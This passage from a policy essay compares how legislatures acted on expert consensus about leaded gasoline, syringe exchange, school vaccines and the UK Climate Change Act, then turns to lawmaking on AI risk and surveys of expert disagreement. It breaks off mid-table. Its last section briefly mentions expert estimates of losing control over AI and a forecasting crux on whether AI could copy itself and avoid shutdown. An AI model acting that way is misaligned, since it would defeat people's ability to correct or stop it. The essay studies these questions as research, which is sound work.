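General Motors found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Three years later, five workers died at a New Jersey refinery that was making the additive. At a federal conference in 1925, Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned that leaded exhaust would slowly poison people in cities. A government committee then studied drivers and garage workers for a few months, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research.

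Industry paid for most of that research. For about four decades the leading authority was Robert Kehoe, medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. He taught that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a certain level. A survey of specialists in the 1950s might well have found a consensus that leaded gasoline was safe. Lead producers had helped to create that consensus, whereas tobacco companies had to cast doubt on the one they faced. The consensus on lead began to break down in 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead.

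The first large cut in leaded gasoline came from a law about smog, so Congress did not have to decide whether the lead harmed children. The 1970 law required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons within about five years. Carmakers planned to comply by using catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so in 1973 the EPA ordered large gas stations to sell unleaded fuel from July 1974. General Motors, which had helped to found Ethyl, now needed gasoline without lead.

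The EPA also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in the rest of their gasoline, this time for health reasons. Ethyl sued, arguing that the agency had not proved harm. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the order 5–4, ruling that the Clean Air Act let the agency act on a significant risk of harm. Doubt about the science was therefore less useful to the lead industry than it had been to tobacco companies in Congress.

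Scientists then learned much from the policy itself. Between 1976 and 1980, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent, closely following the decline in leaded gasoline. In 1979, the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. By the mid-1980s, more than ten years after the EPA had begun to act, specialists broadly agreed that quite low levels of lead were harmful.

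The Reagan administration at first considered loosening the limits. Instead, in 1985, the EPA cut the lead allowed in a gallon of leaded gasoline by about 90 percent, to 0.1 grams, from the start of 1986. Its economists compared the costs and benefits for that year:

| Effect of the 1985 rule in 1986 | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Extra refining costs | −$0.6 billion |
| Lower repair and fuel costs for drivers | $1.1 billion |
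| Children's medical care and schooling | $0.6 billion |
| Less of other air pollutants | $0.2 billion |
| Lower blood pressure in adults | $5.9 billion |

The evidence on blood pressure was new, and the EPA did not rely on it. Drivers' savings alone exceeded the cost to refiners, so even an official who doubted every finding about health had a reason to approve the rule.

Congress banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles in the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, effective at the end of 1995, when little of it was left. Congress also restricted lead paint in 1971, but only in housing that received federal support. A federal agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, banned it from household use in 1978. Neither step removed the old paint from millions of homes, which would have cost far more.

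The agencies depended on Congress for their powers, so experts did not bypass legislators altogether. In 1970 Congress decided in general terms to reduce air pollution, and officials could then apply new evidence without another vote.

### Syringe exchange: the findings Congress asked for

People who share needles can pass on HIV and hepatitis C. Syringe exchanges collect used needles, hand out sterile ones and often help people get tested and treated. The first opened in Amsterdam in 1983.

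In 1988 Congress prohibited federal funding for syringe exchanges. Weinmeyer (2016), in *Needle Exchange Programs' Status in US Politics*, recounts that Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina had equated the exchanges with federal approval of drug abuse. There was little evidence either way when the ban passed, and Congress allowed the Surgeon General to lift it by finding that exchanges would reduce both drug abuse and the risk of HIV.

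In 1995 a panel of the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, concluded that exchanges reduced HIV without increasing drug use, and recommended ending the ban. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also reached a favorable conclusion, as did a National Institutes of Health expert panel in 1997. That year Congress rewrote the condition to let the health secretary release the money after finding that exchanges prevented HIV and did not encourage illegal drug use.

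In April 1998 the secretary, Donna Shalala, announced that exchanges met both conditions. But President Clinton had decided to keep the ban because of the political risk. Later that month the House voted 287–140 for a bill to remove the conditions and prohibit the funding outright, though it never became law. The vote was an unusually direct test of the power of expert agreement, because Congress had specified which scientific findings would satisfy it and the experts had already supplied them.

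Democrats lifted the ban in 2009, when they controlled Congress and the White House. It returned two years later, after Republicans had won the House. According to Weinmeyer, the Obama administration accepted the ban to avoid endangering the whole 2012 budget. KFF Health News' *Needle-Exchange Programs Face New Federal Funding Ban* reports that critics still argued that exchanges could condone or encourage drug use, a claim that the reviews of the 1990s had rejected. The evidence remained consistent throughout this period, while control of Congress changed twice.

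In the meantime, states, cities and charities paid for exchanges where they were legal. In June 2014, 33 states still prohibited them. Congress also barred Washington, D.C., from spending its own tax revenue on exchanges until the end of 2007. The epidemiologist Monica Ruiz and colleagues later estimated that lifting this restriction prevented 120 HIV infections in the city in two years.

An HIV outbreak among people injecting a prescription painkiller in rural southeastern Indiana finally moved Republican leaders on syringe exchange. Weinmeyer puts the final count at 185 cases. In March 2015 Governor Mike Pence, who had opposed exchanges, declared an emergency and allowed temporary ones. Kentucky, across the river, changed its law to permit exchanges. That December Congress let federal money pay for staff, vehicles and rent, though not for syringes. Because syringes are cheap, this removed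 most of the financial obstacle.

The change came from legislators who represented places with severe drug problems. Side Effects Public Media's *Quietly, Congress Lifted Ban On Federal Funding For Needle Exchanges* (2016) reports that two Kentucky Republicans, Representative Hal Rogers and Senator Mitch McConnell, led it in response to the heroin epidemic and the Indiana outbreak. Rogers, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, had supported the ban until that year, according to Truthout's *In Wake of HIV Outbreak, Congress Moves to Lift Ban*.

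*Federal funding for syringe exchange in the US* (2018) argues that the ban lasted, and then ended, mainly because of which people and regions the epidemic affected and how the federal system represented them, and less because of a clash between morality and science. The study draws on archives, news coverage and interviews with six researchers and activists from California, so it is better at tracing the sequence of events than at measuring the effect of each cause. The two explanations overlap, since legislators may find it easier to treat drug use as a moral failing when the people using drugs live in someone else's district. Even the local officials in Lee's experiment, who did not have to vote, moved less on needle exchanges than on rent control or genetically modified food.

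The partial relaxation has not been secure either. In 2021 Congress authorized $30 million for programs to reduce the harms of drug use, including exchanges, but the funding expired at the end of 2024. Roll Call's *Syringe services in limbo under Trump, risking hepatitis C progress* (2026) reports that the administration now forbids grant recipients to use federal money even to pay the people who hand out syringes. A House spending bill for 2027 keeps the language that allows federal support in places at high risk, but in its report on the bill the committee praises the administration for moving away from such support. The Network for Public Health Law's *Federal Restrictions on Funding for Syringe Services Programs* (2019) quotes the CDC's summary that nearly thirty years of research had found comprehensive programs safe, effective and cost-saving.

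### Vaccines: how California tightened its law

School vaccination is the only one of the four cases in which legislatures almost everywhere adopted the experts' remedy. KFF's *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements* (2026), a review by a health research organization, dates the first state mandate to 1855, when Massachusetts required smallpox vaccination. Twenty states required at least one vaccine by 1963, the year the first measles vaccine went on sale, and all fifty did by 1981. Measles outbreaks helped here too. After outbreaks in 1976 and 1977, officials in Alaska and Los Angeles enforced stricter rules, cases fell, and the CDC encouraged other states to follow.

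Most states let parents refuse required school vaccines for religious or personal reasons. After a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in December 2014 infected about 130 people in California, Richard Pan, a pediatrician and state senator, cowrote a bill to end every exemption in the state based on personal belief, including religious belief, and leave only medical ones. Medical organizations supported it, and hundreds of parents came to the hearings to object. The state assembly passed it 46–31, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it on June 30, 2015.

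The share of kindergartners with all their required vaccines rose from 92.8 to 95.6 percent in the first school year under California's law. The law may not account for the whole increase, because an earlier one had required parents to consult a health professional before opting out, and exemptions were already falling. Some parents also switched to medical exemptions, and California tightened the rules for those in 2019. New York, Maine and Connecticut ended nonmedical exemptions between 2019 and 2021. New York acted after a large measles outbreak of its own.

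### Attempts to undo the requirements

Political support for childhood vaccination has weakened since then, although medical organizations' support has not. Anger over COVID-19 mandates strengthened a movement that presents refusing vaccines as a matter of freedom. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became federal health secretary in 2025. That September, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and its surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced that they would try to end every vaccine mandate in the state.

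The table shows how the main efforts stood in early December 2026.

| State | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Broad limits on medical mandates | Became law in 2025 |
| West Virginia | Religious exemptions | House rejected a bill 42–56 in 2025; the governor's order is on hold in court |
| Florida | Exemption for reasons of conscience | Passed the Senate but died in the House in 2026 |
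| Florida | End four requirements by agency rule | Awaiting a hearing on December 14–18 |
| New Hampshire | End all requirements | House killed it 192–155 in 2026 |
| New Hampshire | End the hepatitis B requirement | Senate put it aside for further study in 2026 |
| Arizona | Two broad bans on mandates | Passed in 2026, but the governor vetoed both |

Idaho's law went furthest, and Reuters called it the first state ban on vaccine mandates. KFF still counts Idaho among the states with school vaccine requirements, but says in *A Look at Recent Changes to State Vaccine Requirements for School Children* that the law probably weakens enforcement of those requirements.

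Most other proposals failed. Four of 82 bills to weaken school requirements in 2025 passed, according to the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit (2026). The Association of Immunization Managers' *2025/2026 State Legislative Sessions* (2026) counted 84 bills to loosen requirements or widen exemptions over the following year, and 18 to tighten requirements or narrow exemptions. Only two of these 102 bills became law, both minor New Hampshire measures. One of them let more kinds of health workers sign exemption forms.

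The association, which represents public vaccination programs, concludes that lawmakers remain cautious about dismantling the system. That fits New Hampshire, where 34 Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat the broadest bill, according to The Laconia Daily Sun. It also fits Florida, where the Republican House speaker, Daniel Perez, refused to take up the issue in an April special session. He told reporters he was concerned about children going to school without vaccines "that have been working for decades," according to KFF Health News' *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida*. It does not fit Arizona, where both chambers passed the bans before Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, vetoed them.

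Veto points help explain why so few of these bills passed, because they obstruct repeals as well as new laws. Perez could protect Florida's requirements by doing nothing. Public opinion also helped, since 81 percent of parents in a 2025 national poll supported school requirements and an election was approaching.

Agency rules are easier to remove. Florida's legislature required vaccines against seven diseases, including measles and polio, and let the health department add others. In August 2026 the department proposed to drop the four it had added: chickenpox, hepatitis B, pneumococcal disease and *Haemophilus influenzae* type B, which can cause meningitis. It left a new exemption for moral and ethical beliefs out of the proposal (Sexton 2026, *Exemption for moral, ethical beliefs zapped from DeSantis administration’s proposed vax rule*). A legal petition halted the plan in October. The challengers,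 who include the Florida Academy of Family Physicians, argue that the department did not follow proper procedures (News Service of Florida 2026, *Hearing for physicians' challenge to end vaccine requirements set for Dec. 14-18*). A judge has agreed to hear the case quickly, so the rule could still take effect before Governor DeSantis leaves office on January 5 (Sexton 2026, *‘Ambitious’ timeline means DeSantis could pass new vax rules*).

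Courts have mostly upheld the strict laws so far. On December 3, 2026, the US Supreme Court turned down a Maine father who wanted his son exempted from the state's vaccine requirements (Totenberg and Hopz 2026, *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds*). West Virginia's highest court has combined two cases about religious exemptions but has not yet decided them (Douglas 2026, *Vaccine Cases Combined Before High Court*).

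A vaccine requirement can also lose much of its effect without being repealed. KFF counts at least nine states that have made nonmedical exemptions easier to get since 2025, often through small changes. Texas, for example, now lets parents download the exemption form instead of requesting it in writing. KFF attributes the whole decline in childhood vaccination since 2019 to the growth of such exemptions. In the 2024–25 school year, at least 33 states were below herd immunity, the level of protection that keeps a disease from spreading, compared with 28 before the pandemic, according to an analysis in the Idaho Capital Sun's *States that once led in child vaccination fall as they expand exemptions*.

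Some states had tied their vaccine laws to the advice of a federal expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. This kept the laws up to date automatically, but it also let a new administration change their effect by changing the panel. After the panel stopped recommending hepatitis B vaccination for all newborns in December 2025, legislatures hurried to loosen the tie. The Association of Immunization Managers counted 14 such laws in a year. Many let state health officials or medical societies, such as the American Academy of Pediatrics, decide instead. These legislatures still cared enough about medical consensus to change the law when the panel's advice stopped reflecting it.

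### What four cases can bear

The table compares the cases on four conditions that might explain why expert agreement led to a law, or failed to.

| | Tobacco | Lead in gasoline | Syringe exchange | School vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organized opposition | A rich industry, united until the 2000s | Additive makers and refiners, but carmakers wanted unleaded fuel | Little money behind it | Activist groups, much stronger since COVID-19 |
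| Moral objection | Smokers' freedom to choose | Hardly any | Strong: exchanges seem to condone drug use | Religion and control over one's body |
| Visible victims | Few, since illness comes decades later | Few before blood tests became common | Many, but with little political influence until 2015 | Children, during outbreaks |
| Party division | Moderate, with tobacco states opposed in both parties | Moderate | Strong, with exceptions in 2015 | Weak at first, now growing |

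Four cases are enough to refute simple rules about when legislators follow experts. Legislators can ignore experts even without corporate lobbying, since syringe exchange was delayed for decades with no wealthy industry against it. A shocking event is not necessary for action either. Lead in gasoline had few visible victims and an industry to defend it, yet it disappeared fairly quickly once regulation began.

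These four cases are not enough to rank the four conditions. Even if each condition were simply present or absent, there would be 16 combinations, and the cases cover at most four. Tobacco and lead differ in the strength of the opposition, but also in the cost of a substitute, the number of people who enjoyed the product and whether an agency already had the power to act. Any of these differences could explain why action on lead came faster. All four cases are also famous, and forgotten health proposals might show a different pattern.

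Comparisons over time within one case are more reliable, because more of the background stays the same. Expert opinion on syringe exchange was much the same in 2015 as in 1998, but Hal Rogers changed his position. Pediatricians supported school vaccine requirements in both 2015 and 2026, but many more legislators were trying to end them in 2026. Changes in expert agreement cannot explain either shift. The Indiana outbreak is a likely cause of Rogers's change, though heroin was also spreading into Kentucky at about that time. The politics of COVID-19 is a likely cause of the shift on vaccine requirements, though the administration in Washington also changed at about the same time.

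## How science advice enters legislation in different countries

When an American legislature defeats a bill that the president or governor supports, no one loses office. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's or Germany's, the government needs parliament's support to stay in power. It drafts most of the bills that become law, and legislators from the governing parties usually vote for them. Experts who want to change the law there need to persuade ministers and their officials far more than they need to persuade individual legislators.

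This difference can matter a great deal even if every politician is equally open to evidence. Suppose experts have a 70 percent chance of persuading any one decision-maker. If their proposal needs only one minister's agreement, it has a 70 percent chance of success. If it needs the agreement of a committee chair in each chamber, the leader of each chamber and the president, and each decides independently, the chance falls to 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. The gap is smaller in practice because a British minister has to win over the Treasury, a German minister has to win over coalition partners, and American politicians from the same party tend to agree with each other.

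Having fewer people to persuade helps anyone who wants to change the law, not only experts. A government that doubts the experts can ignore them as easily as another can follow their advice, and a later government can repeal whatever they achieved.

### What parliaments' own advisers do

Several European parliaments set up science offices in the 1980s and 1990s, partly modeled on the US Office of Technology Assessment. Most bills reach members already drafted, so these offices mainly help members question the government and propose amendments.

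Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, writes short, impartial briefings. According to UK Parliament's *How is research used*, POST also looks for topics likely to interest members later and arranges events where they can meet experts. A briefing may give a member an idea for an amendment, but ministers don't have to respond to the briefing.

Ministers normally respond to select committees, groups of members who investigate government departments and take evidence from experts. In 2011 Meg Russell and Meghan Benton estimated that governments accepted about 40 percent of the recommendations in the committee reports they studied. That figure includes recommendations for small changes and for things ministers already planned, but leaves out decisions ministers changed to avoid a critical report.

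Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has had a technology assessment office, known as TAB, since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it, and the Bundestag's research committee chooses its subjects, usually by agreement between the parties. The Bundestag also appoints study commissions, in which legislators and outside experts vote and write a joint report. A quarter of the Bundestag's members can demand a commission, so a large enough opposition does not need the government's consent.

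In 1990 a study commission on the atmosphere called for Germany to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 30 percent by 2005. The government adopted a target of 25 to 30 percent that year and later missed it, even though the collapse of East German industry had reduced emissions sharply. Political parties nominate the experts who help write these commissions' recommendations, so a joint report may reflect bargaining as well as evidence.

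In France, legislators assess the science themselves. The French parliament's science office, created in 1983, consists of 18 deputies and 18 senators, who question scientists and write the reports. In 1990, after protests had halted the search for a place to bury nuclear waste, the deputy Christian Bataille studied the problem for the office. In 1991, he steered a law through the National Assembly that called for 15 years of research on several ways of handling the waste before Parliament chose one. Because Bataille had heard the experts and was also managing the bill, he did not have to persuade someone else to use their advice.

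The European Parliament's science panel, STOA, consists of legislators but commissions most of its studies from outside researchers. Only the European Commission can propose most EU laws, so the studies are most useful when members amend a proposal, as they did with the EU's AI Act.

Nobody has shown which of these arrangements works best. For *A collaboratively derived international research agenda on legislative science advice*, Akerlof, Tyler and colleagues (2019) asked academics, science advisers and policymakers from many countries which questions most needed research. The participants generally agreed that the existing evidence was poor, especially for developing countries. Many of their questions concerned a single institution, place or policy, so the answers are hard to combine into general lessons.

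Even the British evidence is fairly thin. Rose, Kenny and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving the use of evidence in legislatures* that few researchers who study evidence and policy have looked at legislatures. Current and former POST staff helped write one of the few studies that do, Kenny, Rose and colleagues' *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (2017). They knew the institution well but were partly studying their own work.

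### The UK Climate Change Act

Some legislatures have created expert councils by law and required the government to respond to their advice. The best known is Britain's Climate Change Committee (CCC), which Parliament established in the Climate Change Act 2008.

Politicians from several parties helped bring about the Climate Change Act. Ward, in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, traces it to a bill that Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members introduced together in April 2005. The Smith School's *Conservative's plan to scrap net zero target puts UK climate leadership* (2025) recounts that David Cameron, who became Conservative leader that December, was using environmental issues to improve his party's image. His support put pressure on the Labour government to act.

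The UK government's climate bill originally required a 60 percent cut in emissions by 2050. In October 2008 the Committee on Climate Change, which had started work before the law passed, advised a cut of at least 80 percent. The government accepted this and Parliament changed the figure, a rare case of experts so directly changing a number in a law. The House of Commons approved the bill by 463 to 3 on October 28, according to AEF's *Climate Bill to demand that international aviation emissions are ‘taken account of’* (2008).

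The vote makes support for the bill look stronger than it was. The bill passed an earlier stage in June by 344 to 3, but fewer than a third of Conservative members voted for it, according to a critical motion recorded in UK Parliament's *Official Opposition And Climate Change Bill [lords]* (2008). A party whose members stay away can avoid taking a side on a popular bill.

Members were also selective about the science. In *Taming the climate?*, Willis (2017) used the 2008 bill to analyze how politicians talked about climate change. They presented it as an economic and technical problem and said little about abrupt or irreversible changes.

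The Act requires a limit on emissions, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period, usually set about 12 years ahead. The committee recommends a level, the government proposes one, and Parliament votes on it. A government that chooses a different level must publish its reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament every year on progress, and the government must respond.

The UK's Climate Change Committee can't force ministers to act. But campaigners can sue the government if it breaks the Climate Change Act, and they won cases over its climate plans in 2022 and 2024.

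The table shows how Parliament treated the committee's main recommendations. All cuts are from 1990 levels.

| Decision | What the committee advised | What Parliament did |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 target, 2008 | Cut of at least 80% | Adopted it |
| First three budgets, 2009 | 34% cut by 2020, or 42% after a global deal | Adopted 34%; the expected deal never came |
| Fourth budget, 2011 | 50% cut by 2025, and tighter earlier budgets | Adopted 50%, subject to a review, but left the earlier budgets alone |
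| Fifth budget, 2016 | 57% cut by 2030, counting international shipping | Adopted 57% without shipping |
| New 2050 target, 2019 | Net zero emissions | Adopted it |
| Sixth budget, 2021 | 78% cut by 2035 | Adopted it |
| Seventh budget, 2026 | About 87% cut by 2038–2042 | Adopted it |

Ministers have been less willing to follow the committee's advice on how to meet these targets. *The role of independent bodies in climate governance* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2018) reports that the committee repeatedly called for more action on carbon capture, low-carbon heating and farm emissions, with little result. Governments often replied that they would "explore" a proposal or consult on it.

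The UK's Climate Change Act gives experts strong influence over distant emissions targets but much less over the policies needed to meet them. Timing is one likely reason. The government that adopted a 2030 target in 2016 could leave most of the cost to its successors, while replacing gas boilers costs money and annoys homeowners right away.

### How members used the committee's advice

Averchenkova and colleagues also searched the parliamentary record from December 2008 to May 2018 and found 856 mentions of the committee. From 2010 to 2017, members mentioned it almost five times as often as the IPCC. A committee that recommends British budgets is more useful in a British debate than a global review of the science. For every 100 mentions of climate change, members mentioned the committee about 7 times in 2010 and 13 times in 2017.

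Labour members made about 60 percent of the mentions in the Commons and Conservatives just under 25 percent. Labour was in opposition for most of the period, and opposition parties have good reason to quote an official body that criticizes the government. In the debates on carbon budgets, about two-thirds of the references that took a position on the government were critical of it. All the members who used the committee's work to call for action wanted the government to do more.

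*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (2021), a later article by the same researchers, concludes that the committee is mainly a knowledge broker that politicians trust. The researchers found little evidence that governments used the committee to justify decisions they had already made. The first conclusion is only partly convincing. The counts show that members found the committee useful, but a member who already wanted tougher targets would cite it whether or not it had changed their mind. Congressional staff often use science this way, to support positions they already hold. Fankhauser, one of the three researchers, had also served on the committee.

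Two cases in the 2018 report show how hard it is to measure the committee's influence. The committee began calling for electricity market reform in 2009, and Parliament passed a reform in 2013. Averchenkova and colleagues consider the committee instrumental, and the timing is consistent with that. The government also raised spending on flood defenses after members of Parliament quoted the committee's warnings about underinvestment. But the severe floods in the winters of 2013–14 and 2015–16 would have put pressure on ministers anyway.

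The report also cites the lack of criticism in the 2016 budget debates as a sign of growing trust across the major parties. This is weak evidence, because opponents of climate policy may not have spoken.

### The challenge to the Act

In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if her party won the next election, which is due by August 2029. The party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) argues that the law raises energy bills and drives industry out of Britain, and proposes a strategy that puts cheap energy first. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* reports that Reform UK, a party further to the right, has promised to "ditch net-zero."

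Badenoch objects to the cost and to Britain acting faster than other countries, neither of which climate scientists can settle. She did not base her case on doubts about the science, and said in the interview announcing her plan that climate change is "very obviously happening."

Even the committee's own figures have not settled the argument over cost, since the total depends heavily on the end date, as it does in a CBO score. Some Conservatives say the committee's plans would cost £319 billion over 15 years. Ward, who opposes repeal, points out that this figure appears to stop at 2040, about when the committee expects annual savings to overtake annual costs. Counting to 2050 lowers the net cost to £108 billion.

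On June 24, 2026, the Commons approved the seventh carbon budget by 329 to 93. The minister who proposed it said that it followed the committee's advice, according to Westminster Brief (2026). TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) shows that all 85 Conservatives and all six Reform UK members who voted opposed it. Labour's 264 votes alone would have passed it. The committee got the figure it recommended, but it no longer had the main opposition party's support.

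UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists a motion that September by Andrew Bowie, a Conservative, to repeal the Act. Such efforts by individual members rarely succeed without the government's support. After an election, however, a new majority could quickly repeal the Act by an ordinary vote. The House of Lords can usually delay a bill by only about a year, and by convention it does not block the government's election promises. Britain has few veto points, which helped the Act pass and would also make it easy to repeal.

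Germany's 2019 climate law required a ministry to propose new measures when its sector exceeded its annual emissions limit and an expert council had checked the figures. The transport sector kept exceeding its limit, and in 2024 the Bundestag loosened the rule. The government now has to act only if projections two years in a row show that total emissions will exceed the limit.

An expert council can also have little effect if politicians make their decisions elsewhere. ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses* contrasts Britain with Denmark, where parties commit to climate policy through negotiated agreements. Observers thought Denmark's climate council had little influence.

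### Do countries judge experts differently?

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, argues in *Designs on Nature* (2005) that each country has its own accepted ways of testing claims before people rely on them in public decisions. She calls these ways a civic epistemology. In her account, differences between countries' civic epistemologies help explain why the same findings can lead to different laws.

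In her account, Americans tend to trust findings that have survived attack by opponents, and they like numbers. The British put more weight on evidence that people can observe and on experienced experts with a record of public service. Germans look for a body that represents the main viewpoints and reasons its way to a common position.

Jasanoff's main example is biotechnology, including genetically modified (GM) crops. American officials focused on the product. In 1986 the Reagan administration decided that existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests were enough, and Congress has never passed a general law on the safety of GM crops.

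Britain and Germany both passed laws in 1990 that regulated the process of genetic modification itself. British ministers relied on expert committees and, later, field trials in which researchers counted weeds and insects on working farms. Germany had begun in 1984 with a study commission of legislators and experts, and the German debate also covered how a state-supported technology might affect society.

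These institutions fit Jasanoff's account, but she partly infers the national styles from institutions like these, so the fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Veto points and party systems offer a simpler explanation. In the United States, people who preferred the existing laws needed to block a new bill at only one stage.

Electoral rules also help explain German caution. The German Greens, who were hostile to genetic engineering, entered the Bundestag in 1983 with 5.6 percent of the vote, while Britain's Greens won no seats in the 1989 European election despite taking about 15 percent. The German law also had a more immediate cause. In 1989 a court stopped Hoechst from making insulin with modified bacteria because no statute allowed it, which gave industry a reason to want one.

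Culture alone also does not easily explain changes over time. In 1978 the United States restricted CFC sprays while many European governments held back. By the late 1990s, European governments were blocking GM crops that American regulators considered safe. Americans and Europeans are unlikely to have exchanged their habits of reasoning in those 20 years. David Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) finds a similar policy reversal across many health and environmental risks after about 1990.

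Jasanoff can reply that her theory concerns how countries argue about evidence, not how strict their rules are. The theory also helps explain why the British became suspicious of GM food. Ministers had assured them for years that beef was safe, then announced in 1996 that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. If people rely on trusted individuals, one such failure can discredit later advice on a different subject.

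Britain's departure from the EU provides a rough test of the two explanations. EU members share rules on GM crops, and their governments rarely agree on whether to approve a new crop. In 2023, three years after Britain left, Parliament relaxed the rules for gene-edited plants in England. The British had probably not changed how they judged experts, but their government no longer needed other countries to agree.

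Veto points and party systems therefore seem to better explain when a law passes or changes. Jasanoff's account is more useful for predicting which advice people will believe and for explaining why an institution that works in one country may fail in another. A German study commission, for example, gains authority when its members reach a common position. Many members of Congress might see the same agreement as a deal among insiders and want to hear from whoever disagreed.

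## What the evidence implies for lawmaking on AI risk

Some people who worry about AI hope that experts could bring about legislation by settling their disagreements first. Legislators hear respected scientists disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so they can wait for a consensus or quote whichever expert suits them. If the experts agreed, both would be harder.

Legislators quote experts selectively on AI. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's best-known researchers, supported the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, opposed it and pointed to criticism from Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford.

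Few people defend the strongest form of the hope that expert consensus will move legislators. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts to find out why they disagree, hoping to better inform the debate. The economist Ezra Karger argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that congressional hearings on AI already rest on unstated beliefs about the size of the risk, and that experts should state theirs openly. A better debate could help legislators even if it doesn't lead to a law.

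Others doubt that expert disagreement is the main obstacle. García Martínez argues in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that most legislators haven't heard about the danger, and that research seldom reaches them unless someone delivers it in person. She works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

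### How far experts disagree

Surveys give very different impressions of what experts think, largely because they ask different questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey that asked thousands of AI researchers what one thing worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. In a 2023 survey, the median researcher put the chance of an outcome like extinction at 5 percent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. These results are compatible, since a researcher can see a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already spreading.

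O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for such probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Their own survey has a different weakness, because only about 4 percent of the people they invited gave usable answers.

Newer studies also cover smaller disasters. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues had 272 experts rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts could read each other's anonymous reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* draws on a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events).

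| Harm from AI | Period | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21.5% (Saeri and colleagues, average) |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from one event | By 2050 | 62% (median expert), 70% (median superforecaster) |
| A catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid (median expert) |

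Saeri and colleagues call the harm in the first row catastrophic, but a financial loss alone can meet their definition, and a single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. A senator who hears that experts see a large chance of catastrophe within five years could easily imagine something much worse.

Experts and superforecasters nearly agree on the second row. They disagree most about extinction and the loss of human control over AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest international assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which describes itself as a synthesis of the scientific evidence. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the assessment finds that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control vary widely.

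Agreement among experts would also leave much of the uncertainty in place. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts about AI came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If all the experts adopted the typical forecast, the differences between them would disappear, but each would still be as unsure as the typical expert is now.

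### An attempt to make forecasters converge

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes their eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, while nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

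Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The debate also did not cause all of the small movement in estimates. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk, so in their case politics influenced expert opinion.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups. A study of 22 people chosen for their disagreement cannot show how experts in general would respond, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2023. But small changes in belief are common in such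 projects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of researchers who had worked with their scientific opponents reported that beliefs had changed.

The size of the gap may also be a poor guide for lawmakers. Suppose alarming new evidence raised the concerned group's estimate from 20 to 30 percent and the skeptics' from 0.12 to 5 percent. The gap would widen from about 20 points to 25, yet both groups' estimates would make a stronger case for a law.

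One skeptic in the study argued that a 1 percent chance of most people dying calls for the same policy as a 25 percent chance. Whether that is right depends on the cost of the policy. The table uses invented costs for a disaster ($10 trillion) and for three laws, each of which would remove a tenth of the risk.

| Chance of the disaster | Expected benefit of each law | Reporting rules costing $1 billion | Licensing costing $5 billion | Long pause costing $100 billion |
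|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | $1.2 billion | Worth it | Not worth it | Not worth it |
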